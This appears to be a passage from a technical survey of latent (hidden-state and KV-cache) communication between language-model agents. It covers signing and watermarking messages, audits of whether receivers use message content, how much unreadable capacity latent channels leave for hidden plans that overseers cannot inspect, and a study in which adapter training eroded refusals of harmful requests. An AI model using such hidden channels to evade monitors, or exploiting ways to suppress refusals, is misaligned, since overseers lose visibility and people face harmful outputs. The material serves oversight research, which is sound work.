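Ten models need ten encoder-decoder pairs and 18 simple maps, two for each model except the reference model, which needs no conversion. The engineers train each pair using only its own model. The model reads a text normally and then receives the same text through the image vectors. Training brings its hidden state and predictions in the second case close to those in the first. The engineers then calculate the maps by ridge regression from 300 texts that all the models have encoded.

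Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested six combinations of four small models, each with about 1.6 to 4 billion parameters. Accuracy averaged 6.0 percentage points higher than with text, and the system ran 1.69 times as fast. Average accuracy rose in five of the six combinations.

A shared format could make monitoring much easier, because an overseer could train one monitor and apply it to every model's messages. In Vision Wormhole, these messages are also all the same size, and agents add them to a common memory that later agents read, so a platform could record the whole exchange in one place. If caches from different models look alike in the shared format, a monitor trained on three models might also work on a fourth. Neither group trained a monitor, so this remains a prediction. But if the caches do look alike, the overseer could no longer tell from the message itself which model had sent it.

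The same design can spread a fault to every agent. Dery and colleagues showed that adapters can transfer soft prompts, which are vectors trained to replace written instructions for a task, between models. They trained soft prompts on one model for 200 test tasks and translated them for another. The second model did far better with these than with random vectors, and nearly as well as with soft prompts trained on it directly. This required first tuning the adapters on about 5,800 similar tasks. Still, if a state that changes one model's behaviour can work on the others, a harmful state could too.

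Vision Wormhole's reference model is another weak point. The maps are fitted to reproduce the reference encoder's vectors, so they will tend to lose whatever that encoder misses. Two other models would lose that information even when they exchange messages only with each other. By contrast, with an adapter for each pair, a bad adapter affects only one direction between two models. The shared format still seems better for oversight, because few operators could test 90 adapters thoroughly.

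### Binding a message to its sender

An operator can protect the adapter from tampering by storing a fingerprint of its weights and checking the weights against it before each use. Messages are harder to protect because each one is new.

In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) tested a method on a system in which several specialist agents each held part of the evidence for a question. Each specialist sent its full KV cache and a short written statement to a coordinating agent. All the agents were copies of one model, Qwen3-4B in the main tests, so the system used no adapter.

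Every cache travels with a signed manifest. The manifest names the sender, the session and the model, and describes the cache's dimensions and number format. It also contains a digest of the written statement and one of the cache. A digest is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and changing a single number in the cache gives a completely different one. The system then calculates a tag from the manifest and a secret key $k$:

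$$t=\mathrm{HMAC}_k\big(\text{sender},\ \text{session},\ \text{model},\ H(\text{statement}),\ \text{dimensions},\ H(\text{cache})\big)$$

Here $H$ is the digest and HMAC is a standard function whose output nobody can produce without the key. Before the coordinator uses the cache, the system recalculates the digests and the tag. If someone has altered the cache, paired it with another statement or reused it from an earlier session, the tag doesn't match and the system rejects the cache.

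The check accepted all 774 honest messages and rejected all 295 altered ones. Those runs used stored descriptions of the caches because the original experiments hadn't saved every value. In separate tests on real caches, the check caught a change to a single value.

A system also needs a rule for what to do after a rejection. On one set of 65 questions, the coordinator got 33.8 per cent exactly right when it left out the rejected specialist's cache, about the same as the 32.3 per cent it got with every cache intact. It got only 18.5 per cent when it replaced the cache with the specialist's written statement. On 100 questions of another kind, the two rules did about equally well.

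The caches for one question averaged about 279 megabytes. Calculating a digest of that much data should take a modern processor less than a second.

Beheshti and Xu (2026), in *KVMARK*, put the proof of origin into the cache itself, as a watermark. At each layer, a secret key selects 16 of the 128 numbers in every key and value. The sender's software adds a small amount $\alpha$ to some of these numbers and subtracts it from others, following a pattern of signs $\sigma=\pm1$ that also comes from the secret key. To check a cache, the verifier recreates the pattern, multiplies each selected number by its sign and takes the average:

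$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i+\alpha\sigma_i)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sigma_i v_i+\alpha$$

The original numbers $v_i$ mostly cancel out because the signs are random, so the average is close to $\alpha$. With the wrong key, the $\alpha$ terms cancel too and the average is close to zero. KVMARK converts these averages into a score for the whole cache and accepts the cache if the score is above 0.01.

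Beheshti and Xu tested KVMARK on LatentMAS with four Qwen3-4B agents. All 1,500 watermarked messages passed verification with the right key, and none passed with a wrong one. The lowest score with the right key was 0.291, and the highest with a wrong key was 0.007. Accuracy on school mathematics was 92.4 per cent with the watermark and 92.0 per cent without it. To stop someone from reusing an old cache, they also made the key depend on the question, which reduced the number of reused caches that passed from 500 out of 500 to one.

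The watermark is much better evidence of where a cache came from than of whether it has been altered. Beheshti and Xu report that KVMARK detected every altered cache, but those caches scored above 0.01, so they would pass under KVMARK's own rule. In one test, the alterations cut the system's accuracy from 92.4 to 1.4 per cent, yet the altered caches still scored 0.302 on average. Untouched caches averaged 0.307 and typically varied by about 0.009, so a stricter threshold wouldn't separate the two. The researchers could identify which layers had changed by comparing average scores over 500 questions before and after the alterations, but a receiver has no untouched copy to compare with.

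KVMARK also becomes slow on longer caches. In a short test on a cache covering 14 tokens, adding the watermark took about 224 milliseconds and checking it took about 154. Both times grow in proportion to length, so at 1,400 tokens they would be roughly 22 and 15 seconds. Beheshti and Xu expect that better code could reduce these times substantially.

Unlike a signature on a single message, a watermark can show whether a later agent ignored its input and started afresh. Agents in LatentMAS add to the cache without changing what is already there, so the planner's watermark should still be present when the last agent receives the cache. The verifier found it in all 500 normal runs, but in at most five out of 500 runs when an agent in between had started afresh.

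An adapter breaks both signatures and watermarks, because translation changes every number. Signatures are fairly simple to fix. The program running the adapter can check the sender's tag, translate the cache and issue a new tag that covers the original, the translation and the adapter's version. The program then needs its own signing key, so protecting the program becomes more important. Watermarks have no such fix yet, and Beheshti and Xu call carrying them between different kinds of model an open challenge.

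### What a valid signature leaves open

A manifest proves that a statement and a cache were sent together, but not that they agree. In Brito and Baquero's system the specialist produces the two separately, and the cache contains its private evidence and several steps of unwritten thinking. On 7,405 questions that required combining facts, the coordinator got 45.0 per cent exactly right with the caches and 24.4 per cent with only the written statements. The caches evidently contained a great deal that the statements left out, so a harmless statement is poor evidence that the cache sent with it is harmless.

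Brito and Baquero also tested a verifier that could exclude specialists based on their statements. When the fault was in the caches, the statements still looked plausible. Even with the verifier, the coordinator got only about 14 or 15 per cent of its answers right, compared with 32.3 per cent when there was no fault. The verifier wasn't much better when the fault was in the text. In a test where one specialist per question supported a wrong answer, it excluded 33 of the 65 misleading specialists and 89 of the 188 honest ones.

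A cache can arrive unaltered and still do harm, because the sender may have misread its evidence or been given bad instructions. In the test with misleading specialists, the coordinator gave the specialist's wrong answer to 27 of the 65 questions without a verifier. Its accuracy fell from 32.3 to 23.1 per cent, although with so few questions the fall could be due to chance. Signatures on those specialists' messages would all have been valid. KVMARK has the same limit, since an agent that reads its input and adds its own watermark will pass the check whatever its message contains.

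Brito and Baquero also tried to recognise bad caches from the numbers in them. Their detectors caught crude changes, but someone who knew how the detectors worked could evade them. They therefore recommend signatures, and claim only that these catch changes made after the sender has finished the cache.

### Verifying the adapter itself

A signature can confirm which adapter translated a message, but someone still has to establish that the adapter works properly. This is far easier when it is linear. The maps in Vision Wormhole have the form $f(x)=xW+b$, so adding a change $d$ to a message always has the same effect on the output, whatever the message was:

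$$f(x+d)-f(x)=dW$$

An engineer can work out from $W$ which differences between messages the map enlarges and which it erases. Each map takes in 512 numbers, so 513 test inputs are enough to recover it. An input of all zeros gives $b$, and an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere gives one row of $W$ after subtracting $b$. Ridge regression also has only one solution for given data, so an outsider with the same encoded texts can recalculate the map's 262,656 numbers and compare them with the ones in use.

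None of this works for a deep fuser such as Cache-to-Cache. Its response to a change in one part of a message depends on the rest of the message, so it can pass every test an engineer thinks of and still behave differently on the next input. Its output also depends on the receiver's cache, so the same message can produce different corrections for two receivers, and the engineer would have to test combinations of messages and receiver caches. If an outsider trains a second fuser on the same data, its weights will probably still differ from the original's.

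Simplicity may cost little in performance. Dery and colleagues compared linear and deep adapters between two 200-million-parameter models that differed only in their random starting weights. They measured how well each model predicted text from the other's cache:

| Adapter | Size of all adapters together | Prediction error, first model | Prediction error, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No translation | None | 4.941 | 3.967 |
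| Linear | 269 million parameters | 3.090 | 3.110 |
| Deep | 238 million parameters | 3.076 | 3.110 |
| Deep | 645 million parameters | 3.056 | 3.076 |
| The model's own cache | None | 3.089 | 3.117 |

The linear adapters did about as well as each model's own cache, and the largest deep adapters did only slightly better. But the two models had the same design and training data, which is about the easiest case for a linear map. Models from different companies may need more than a linear map.

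The simple maps in Vision Wormhole sit between an encoder and a decoder with six layers each. An engineer can verify the maps completely and still not know what the encoder and decoder do to a message, which may be more than the maps do.

### Adapters between companies

When one company runs all the agents, it can hold the adapters, the keys and the logs, but control is harder when the agents belong to different companies. Liu notes that methods which pass hidden states need access to the internals of both models, and recommends text when organisations have to work together. For a link across a trust boundary, Liu suggests sending a short readable message with the latent one and binding the two cryptographically and in meaning. A signed manifest provides the cryptographic binding, but nobody yet has a general way to bind the messages in meaning.

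Who sees what depends on who runs the adapter. If the receiver's company runs it, that company gets the sender's untranslated states, which may reveal more than the sender's company meant to share. If the sender's company runs it, the receiver takes in numbers from software that the receiver's company can't inspect. A platform between them could check the traffic in both directions, but both companies would have to trust it with their agents' internal states. The choice matters a good deal in medicine. Liu and colleagues mention a system for diagnosing rare diseases, in which agents at different hospitals condense clinical evidence into small blocks of KV cache.

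An adapter's training method affects who can control it. Training an adapter end to end requires tracing errors back through the receiver's layers, which takes deep access to the receiver as well as the sender's internal states. With the Vision Wormhole method, each company could privately train an encoder and decoder on its own model, and the companies would only have to share their encoded versions of the same 300 texts to connect them. A platform could then hold the maps and record messages in the shared format without having either model's weights. The researchers ran all the models themselves, so no one has tried this between companies. If a company later retrained its encoder, its maps would be out of date, so each message should include the encoder version that produced it.

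The keys would also need a different arrangement. In KVMARK, one operator holds a master secret and can derive every agent's key from it, and rival companies are unlikely to give anyone that power. Brito and Baquero's tags use the same key for signing and checking, so a company that can check a tag can also forge one. If a message caused harm, each company could say the other had made it. Public-key signatures avoid this because the sender signs with a private key that it never shares, and anyone can check the signature with a public key.

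## How much an adapter can carry, and how much the receiver uses

An overseer can use a valid signature to verify who sent a message and that nobody has altered it since, but not to measure how much information it contains. Latent messages take up far more storage than text. Researchers have tested how much of a latent message the receiver uses, mostly by swapping one message for another and checking how this affects the answers.

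### The ceiling

A token chosen from a vocabulary of about 150,000 carries at most

$$\log_2 150{,}000\approx 17.2\text{ bits}$$

and it carries that much only if every token is equally likely, which is never true of real sentences. Eighty tokens therefore carry fewer than 1,400 bits. The adapter that Huzaifa and colleagues built between Llama and Qwen delivers up to 80 states at each step, with 2,048 numbers in each. At 16 bits per number, that comes to

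$$80\times 2{,}048\times 16=2{,}621{,}440\text{ bits}$$

or about 1,900 times the limit for eighty tokens. KV caches are larger still. Qwen3-8B stores 73,728 numbers for every token, so its cache for an 80-token text takes up about 94 million bits.

Storage size is only an upper bound on information. A model computes its cache from the text with fixed arithmetic, so there can't be more different caches than different texts. Anyone who has the model can rebuild all 94 million bits of the cache from fewer than 1,400 bits of text. The same reasoning applies to the unwritten thinking in LatentMAS. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) points out that the sender's part of that system involves no random choices, so its message depends only on its prompt and its weights. The message can save the receiver work, because the sender has already done some of the computing,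 but it can't contain a fact that was in neither the prompt nor the weights.

Zou and colleagues offer a theoretical estimate that is lower than the storage size but still very large. They assume that a state is a sum of independent directions, as many as it has numbers, and that each direction is present, absent or reversed. A state with $d$ numbers then has $3^d$ possible values. If $m'$ tokens from a vocabulary $V$ are to express $m$ such states without loss, there must be at least as many texts as sequences of states:

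$$|V|^{m'}\ge 3^{dm}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad m'\ge \frac{\log 3}{\log |V|}\,dm$$

For Qwen3-4B, whose states have 2,560 numbers, this works out to about 236 tokens per state, and for Qwen3-14B about 471. The theorem counts the states that could exist if the assumption held. It does not show how many of them a model produces or whether a receiver could tell them apart.

### Signalling and listening

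Researchers who trained simple game-playing agents to communicate met this problem years before anyone connected language models this way. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two things that people often confuse. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it has observed or is about to do, and positive listening if its behaviour changes with the messages it receives. In the paper's experiments, agents learned to signal even when no other agent was listening.

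Lowe and colleagues found that an agent's messages can predict its own moves even when they give the other agent no information. They trained two agents on a game in which each picked a move and received a reward that depended on both moves. The rewards changed at random every round, and before moving, each agent could send the other one symbol. After training, the symbols predicted the sender's next move, so the agents appeared to be announcing their plans. The researchers then repeated the training but replaced every symbol with a random one before the other agent saw it. The link between an agent's symbol and its own move was about as strong as before (0.198 on their measure, against 0.202).

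The signalling was a side effect of each agent using the same internal layers to choose its move and its symbol, which let information about the move leak into the symbol. When the researchers gave the two choices separate networks, the measure fell to 0.028. They also changed the symbols in finished games, which hardly affected the other agent's choice of move in 89 per cent of the smallest games and nearly all of the largest.

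An overseer who decodes a plan from a logged message therefore still can't tell whether the receiver acted on it. Blanking out the message and checking whether performance falls is not a reliable test either, because, as Lowe and colleagues explain, a network may fail on an input unlike its training inputs even if the original message contained nothing useful.

### Replacing a message with one from another question

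A fairer test replaces the message with a genuine one from the wrong question. Zhang and Emu, in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, built their audit around this idea and applied it to LatentMAS, where all the agents are copies of one model. They ran the receiver on each question in four settings:

- with no message
- with the message the sender produced for this question
- with a message of similar length that the same sender produced for another question in the same test
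- with a message the receiver produced for itself, using the same amount of computation

Write $U$ for the receiver's average accuracy in each setting. The total effect of the sender's message then splits into two parts:

$$U_{\text{this}}-U_{\text{none}}=(U_{\text{other}}-U_{\text{none}})+(U_{\text{this}}-U_{\text{other}})$$

The first part is what remains when the message is about something else. The second is the difference that this question's content makes. (The same swap can give a running measure of influence, which an overseer might use as an alarm.) The tests were school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice science (ARC-Challenge) and competition mathematics (MATH-500), and the effects below are in percentage points:

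| Test and model | Questions | Runs | Total effect | Kept with another question's message | Due to this question's content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 100 | 3 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 60 | 2 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B | 80 | 2 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-8B | 40 | 2 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 60 | 1 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
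| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 40 | 1 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

In the first row, the total of −1.00 combines two larger, opposite effects. A message about another question lowers accuracy by 6.17 points, and the right content raises it by 5.17 points relative to that. The 95 per cent intervals for both effects exclude zero. So the receiver does respond to the content, but the right content only cancels most of the harm of getting a message at all.

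On MATH-500, the smaller model gained 15 points from the sender's message, and more than half of that gain remained when the message was about a different problem. That part of the gain didn't come from a solution to the problem at hand. It may have come from the sender's instructions, which are also in the cache and hardly vary between questions. The other 6.67 points amount to four questions out of 60 in a single run, with an interval from 0.42 to 12.50, so the true figure could be close to zero or nearly double.

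Comparing the sender's messages with ones the receiver made for itself gave mixed results. On GSM8K with the smaller model, the sender's message did 2.00 points worse, though the interval includes zero. On MATH-500 with the larger model, it did 10.00 points better, with an interval from 2.50 to 20.00, although content accounted for only 1.88 points when the message was compared with those from other questions. Zhang and Emu set a one-point margin for calling an effect negligible, and none of their intervals for content or for the value of a separate sender was narrow enough to fit within it.

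### When the receiver needs the message

Cheng and colleagues ran a similar audit of LatentMAS with far more data, usually 500 questions and five runs per test. Qwen3-8B scored 93.68 per cent on GSM8K whether it received the correct message or one from another question. The largest difference for any Qwen3 model was 1.52 percentage points, for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, where Zhang and Emu had estimated 5.17. The settings were not identical, but Cheng and colleagues' estimate deserves more weight because it is based on 2,500 answers rather than 300.

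In all seven Qwen3 tests, the audit showed statistically that having the right question's message made a difference of less than 2.8 points in either direction. Cheng and colleagues chose that margin because it is the average advantage over text that Zou and colleagues reported for the same arrangement of agents. With a Mistral model, they also found no advantage from having the right question's message, but the data were too imprecise to establish the same limit.

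On medical exam questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 14.7 points, while replacing it with another question's cache lowered it by 0.4. This supports the warning about blank messages, because a test with zeros alone would have suggested that the agents were communicating a great deal.

In all these tests the receiver could read the question and solve it alone, so it is not surprising that it made little use of the message. Cheng and colleagues therefore built a task the receiver could not solve alone. The sender read four invented facts, each pairing a meaningless name with a meaningless word, such as "invyqqz" with "zevrlel". The receiver had to say which of the four names went with a given word, and it could learn the pairs only from the sender's cache.

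With the right cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache containing four irrelevant pairs, it got 23 to 25 per cent right, about what guessing would give. With a cache from another question, it gave the answer that fitted the other question about 64 per cent of the time. Results were similar when the researchers wrote the facts as short paragraphs, and across three model families. Mistral-Nemo-12B was the weakest, at about 85 per cent, compared with nearly 100 per cent when its prompt included the facts as text.

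So a receiver can take new facts from a latent message almost perfectly without training if the sender is a copy of itself. But when Cheng and colleagues gave the same task to Cache-to-Cache, using its published adapter from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B, the receiver got 114, 114 and 117 answers right out of 500 with the correct message, and 104, 111 and 126 with the message for another question. As far as the audit could detect, none of the private facts reached the receiver.

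The likely reason is that Fu and colleagues designed and trained this adapter for two models given the same text, so it never had to deliver information the receiver lacked. This also fits their finding that a second copy of the receiver was nearly as useful a sender as a different model. Cheng and colleagues tested only one version of the adapter, and they do not claim that its gains on ordinary benchmarks are false. But an adapter can evidently improve a receiver's answers without delivering the sender's information.

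### Where blank messages did better

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, found that latent messages could make a system worse than leaving them out. In LatentMAS, a planner, a critic and a refiner each think without writing, and a final agent answers. The final agent also receives the other agents' prompts through the cache, and those prompts might help by themselves. The researchers therefore added one ingredient at a time and averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks, in per cent:

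| What the final agent works with | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 77.06 | 79.14 |
| The question and its own role instructions | 76.51 | 79.05 |
| The same, plus the other agents' prompts | 79.16 | 81.64 |
| The same, plus 20 latent steps from each agent (LatentMAS) | 72.92 | 64.20 |
| The same, with zeros in place of the latent inputs | 78.93 | 82.59 |
| The other agents' prompts and written messages | 80.56 | 82.99 |

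The other agents' prompts helped a little, but adding the latent steps then lowered performance by 6.24 points on the smaller model and about 17.4 on the larger one. Feeding in zeros at the same positions instead removed nearly all of that drop. Zeros are a more informative test than usual here because the system did well with them, so they can't have disrupted the model much.

The ladder also changes how to interpret a result that favours LatentMAS. Zou and colleagues reported that Qwen3-14B's score on GSM8K rose from 85.6 per cent with no latent steps to 90.3 with ten and 92.0 with 80. But Yang and colleagues point out that with no latent steps, the software discards the earlier agents' cache. The initial rise to 90.3, which is most of the gain, may therefore come from the other agents' prompts in that cache rather than from the latent steps.

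The size of the losses is less certain than their direction. Much of the loss was in programming, where Qwen3-8B scored 26.5 per cent on one benchmark, often failing because its output wasn't valid code. Zou and colleagues had reported 74.6 per cent for the same model and benchmark, after tuning their settings. Yang and colleagues also ran their main comparison only once. Even so, on the five non-programming benchmarks, the latent steps never improved on the prompts alone by more than 0.23 points.

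Most of Qwen3-8B's lost accuracy came from the matrix that makes each hidden state resemble an input before a LatentMAS agent feeds it back into itself. Removing the matrix brought the model's accuracy back up to 81.47 per cent, but barely changed Qwen3-4B's. The smaller model's trouble seems to come from repeating the latent steps, since its accuracy fell from 79.45 per cent with one step to 64.29 per cent with 80.

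*On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS* reports ablations of the same matrix on three reasoning benchmarks. Replacing it with the identity matrix, which leaves every state unchanged, caused no statistically significant loss on any of them. This is expected for some models, because the formula already gives almost exactly the identity matrix when a model uses the same table of vectors to read tokens and to choose which ones to write, as Qwen3-4B does. A more telling ablation removed the transfer between agents entirely, and the system did as well or better on mathematics and science.

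On programming, the ablation study found that latent messages helped compared with a single agent, while Yang and colleagues found that they hurt. In both studies, agents that wrote to each other in text did considerably better than both a single agent and agents that used latent messages.

Translation can still matter. LatentMAS's matrix works inside each agent, and the receiver gets the rest of the cache regardless of the matrix. In StateBridge, the receiver gets the message only as rotated vectors, so a worse map does more damage there. The loss Peng and colleagues found with ridge regression was mostly in programming, where accuracy on one benchmark fell from 82.3 to 63.6 per cent. On multiple-choice science, accuracy fell by less than a percentage point.

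### Trained channels that deliver facts

The clearest evidence that a trained adapter can deliver specific facts comes from diffusion language models, which start with masked text and revise it over several passes instead of writing one token after another. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) connected copies of one such model through a small adapter without changing the model's weights. Each message was only four vectors of 128 numbers, or 8,192 bits at 16 bits per number, about 1/320 of the storage size of Huzaifa and colleagues' 80 states.

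In one task, a first agent knew which of ten slots it needed but had no table of codes, while a second agent had the table but did not know the slot. The first had to send a request and the second had to send a reply. They succeeded every time with the right messages, 9.8 per cent of the time without messages, and never with messages from other examples. Changing an entry in the table changed the first agent's answer to match. On a simpler task, a much smaller model succeeded 72.9 per cent of the time with the right message and 9.3 per cent with a wrong one, a difference of 63.6 percentage points (interval 61.5 to 65.8).

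The researchers also used 1,000 school science questions that each require two facts, and gave each agent one fact and four distractors. The receiver answered 72.6 per cent correctly without messages, 80.8 per cent with the right messages and 46.8 per cent with messages from questions that had a different answer. Gazzaev and colleagues call the 34.0-point difference between the last two scores the content effect, with an interval from 30.7 to 37.2. Only 8.2 of those points are a gain over having no message, and the other 25.8 are the loss caused by wrong messages. That loss matters to an overseer at least as much as the gain, because it means the receiver often follows a message even when it could have done better alone.

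In these four-exchange runs, the agents sent each other provisional states while still working. A single exchange just before the final answer did better, at 87.8 per cent, but it reached only 10.8 per cent on the slot task, which needs a request and then a reply.

These tasks need very little information. Naming one of ten slots takes 3.3 bits, and choosing among the eight answers to a science question takes three bits. Training also favored messages that carried little information, because it first taught the adapter to preserve the slot, the code or the answer label. On the science questions, the message may therefore have contained little more than the sender's guess. Each task had its own adapter, and first attempts to reuse one on a different kind of task gave no detectable benefit.

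Wenzel compared text with messages made of sparse autoencoder features to see what text leaves out. A probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise a property from a model's internal numbers, identified the concept correctly 99.4 per cent of the time from the features and 80.4 per cent from text. The features took up 28 times less space than the full states. When Wenzel converted states to text and back, 88 per cent of the original features disappeared and different ones took their place.

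The features were also preserved fairly well in translation between different models. After a Procrustes rotation between Llama and Mistral, the closest match to a translated state was the right one 92 per cent of the time. The rotation lowered performance by 3 to 10 percentage points compared with working inside one model, and more flexible maps did better.

Yet the extra information did not improve results on tasks about concepts in several languages. Latent messages matched text but never beat it, and adding the features to text did not help. Wenzel had expected a benefit and concluded that the lost features mostly or entirely describe surface form, such as wording, rather than the meaning a task depends on. In Lowe and colleagues' terms, the latent channel had more signalling than text but gave the receiver nothing more to act on.

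The positive and negative findings are compatible. Latent messages made a large difference when the sender knew something the receiver needed and the channel could deliver it. On ordinary benchmarks where every agent sees the whole question, the sender often had nothing to add. Most papers proposing latent communication use these benchmarks, so their accuracy figures are weak evidence of how much an adapter could transfer between agents with different jobs.

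### What probes recover

Another way to find out what a message contains is to train probes on it directly. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* (ICML 2026) did this for a system of four latent agents working on mathematics, science and programming. The probes identified almost perfectly the kind of task and which agent a state came from. Neither result is surprising, because the questions look quite different across tasks and each agent role had its own instructions.

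Probes could also predict to some extent whether the answer would be correct, most clearly from the middle layers. But they worked equally well on a single agent working alone, so the signal comes from the underlying model rather than from the agents' collaboration. The agents' states largely repeated one another's information, and the vast majority of the available space was effectively unused.

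Yang and colleagues probed for finer detail, using 198 graduate-level science questions labelled by field (physics, chemistry or biology) and by subfield. They scored the probes out of 100, weighting each label equally. A probe for the subfield, given the planner's first state in Qwen3-8B, scored 47 with latent thinking and 44 with text. With 20 states, the score for text rose to 62 and the score for latent thinking fell to 23. A probe given only zeros scored 6.

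Twenty states give a probe more than 80,000 numbers per question, which could mislead any classifier when there are only 198 questions. But the score rose with the same number of text states, so the decline with latent states is probably real. As the agent goes on thinking without words, its states seem to keep the broad subject and lose the details.

Probes detect only what researchers think to look for, and these probes were simple. A probe for the subfield would miss a plan that the agent had encoded in an unexpected way. Turning a whole message into readable text is a different and harder problem.

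### Room to hide and room to cut

The unused capacity worries people who see the adapter as a hidden channel. A signal to go ahead takes one bit, and a 25-token plan takes at most about 430 bits. In theory, even the 8,192-bit messages between the diffusion models could hold 19 such plans. Limited capacity would therefore not prevent the hidden handovers that *Persistent Latent Misalignment, a new dimension of misalignment?* warns about.

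KVMARK, Beheshti and Xu's watermark, is a working example of information that fits into the unused space without disturbing anything. An overseer who didn't know about the watermark would have had no reason to suspect it from the agents' results.

A separate program with the key reads the watermark, however, and the agents themselves ignore it. A hidden plan would matter only if the receiver acted on it. That seems easy between two copies of one model, since the receiver in Cheng and colleagues' audit picked up invented facts without any training. It seems harder through an adapter trained for a narrow purpose, since Cache-to-Cache did not deliver the invented facts and the diffusion models' adapters did not transfer to new tasks. Both results offer some reassurance about accidental leaks, but they come from a few small models, and neither group looked for hidden plans.

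For someone who wants to use the adapter as an inspection point, unused space is an opportunity to make messages smaller. A sparse message sends only the active features at each position. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the cost as

$$\text{bits}=N\,k\,(b_{\text{index}}+b_{\text{value}})$$

where $N$ is the number of positions, $k$ is the number of active features at each, and the two $b$ terms are the bits needed to name a feature and give its strength. The paper uses a dictionary of 4,096 features, so naming one takes 12 bits. With 16 active features and 16 bits for each strength, a position costs 448 bits, and 80 positions cost 35,840.

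That is a 73rd of the size of Huzaifa and colleagues' 80 states, and an overseer would have 16 features per position to examine instead of 2,048 numbers. It is still 26 times the limit for eighty tokens, which leaves plenty of room to hide information. The paper includes no comparison with simpler ways of compressing messages to the same size, which might work just as well.

Some cuts have done little harm, as with Interlat's eight-state messages, but cutting can also remove information the receiver needs. Cheng and colleagues tested KVComm, a method that sends only some layers of the cache, between two copies of Qwen3-8B. They sent 11 of the 36 layers, chosen using examples of the same task. The receiver correctly answered 31 to 33 per cent of the questions about invented facts, compared with 22 to 23 per cent when it received the message for a different question. With the whole cache, it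 answered 100 per cent correctly.

The same cut might have seemed harmless on a benchmark that the receiver can solve alone, because the receiver would have needed little from the message. Before shrinking a channel, an engineer should therefore test the effect on tasks where the sender knows something that the receiver needs.

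## What end-to-end training does to the adapter

A test with private facts can show whether an adapter delivers what the receiver needs, but not whether the adapter has changed how the receiver responds to requests it should refuse. Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests. Huzaifa and colleagues checked whether two such models still refuse them when connected by an adapter. All three systems they tested became less safe, even though adapter training doesn't change either model's weights.

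### Harmless training, more harmful answers

The simplest of the three systems pairs a Llama planner with a Qwen solver, each with 3 billion parameters. Another is a chain of three smaller models in which Gemma plans, Llama refines and Qwen solves. In the last, two small expert models send messages to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which writes the answer. The researchers built each system twice, once with text messages and once with adapters.

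The adapters were trained on mathematics problems, with reference solutions as targets for the last agent's answer (supervised training). None of the examples contained a harmful request.

The researchers then gave every system 1,133 harmful requests from four public test sets. For three of the sets, a classifier counted how often the system did what the request asked. For the fourth, StrongREJECT, a grading model scored how much the answer would help someone with bad intentions. All the scores run from 0 to 100, and higher means more harmful compliance:

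| System | Messages | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench | AdvBench | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | Text | 4.0 | 8.6 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Two agents | Adapter | 39.3 | 36.9 | 36.6 | 11.5 | 31.1 |
| Chain of three | Text | 6.0 | 6.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Chain of three | Adapters | 38.8 | 35.0 | 26.7 | 26.1 | 31.7 |
| Experts and summariser | Text | 19.4 | 18.8 | 9.9 | 1.7 | 12.5 |
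| Experts and summariser | Adapters | 29.4 | 11.8 | 27.7 | 14.4 | 20.8 |

Eleven of the twelve scores rose. The expert system's compliance on StrongREJECT fell by 7 points, and that system also had the smallest rise overall. Its final agent is the largest model in the study, which might have helped, but its agents are also arranged differently, so the results can't separate the two factors.

An operator who tested only for usefulness would have concluded that the adapters improved the systems. Systems with adapters did better in five of six comparisons on competition mathematics (MATH-500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). The expert system's science score rose from 34.7 to 43.2 per cent, and its average time per question fell from 8.4 to 3.3 seconds.

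The systems with adapters differed from the text systems in two ways, since they exchanged latent messages and had also been trained. Huzaifa and colleagues separated these effects in the two-agent system by running it with an untrained adapter. Harmful compliance was 8.5, about the same as the 9.0 for the receiver working alone. Training therefore accounts for about 23 of the 27 points between text and the trained adapter. The other four may arise because a planner that refuses in text gives the solver a refusal to read, though the researchers didn't test this.

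The safety test prompts also told the final agent to "respond directly and completely". This may have raised compliance in general, but it can't explain the gap between the trained and untrained adapters.

Nobody ran the same test on an adapter fitted to match the states the text would have produced in the receiver. If such an adapter is accurate, it should preserve refusals fairly well, because the receiver gets roughly those states. The effect of an inaccurate adapter is harder to predict, because some of its errors could fall in a direction that affects refusal.

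### How the refusals disappear

Most of the damage happens at the very start of the answer. Huzaifa and colleagues measured the probability that the two-agent system's receiver would begin its response to a harmful request with a refusal:

| What the receiver gets besides the request | Probability of opening with a refusal |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.82 |
| A text message | 0.84 |
| A message from the untrained adapter | 0.94 |
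| A message from the trained adapter | 0.29 |

They then fixed the opening tokens of the receiver's answer and let it continue freely. With "I" as the first token, harmful compliance fell from 31.1 to 9.6. It fell to 3.7 with "No" and to 1.6 with "Sorry". A five-token refusal phrase reduced it to zero.

A model tends to continue as its answer began, whether by giving more steps after "Step 1" or by explaining why it won't help after "Sorry". The receiver could evidently still refuse, but the adapter's messages made it less likely to begin a refusal. Huzaifa and colleagues connect this to earlier research which found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a model's response. If that is the explanation, models whose safety training also affects later tokens might be more resistant.

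Forcing a refusal is a blunt test, though, because it also cut the receiver's compliance when it worked alone, from 9.0 to 1.5, and would presumably make it turn down harmless requests. The result for "I" is more informative because a helpful answer can also begin with "I". That one word brought compliance back almost to the level of the untrained adapter.

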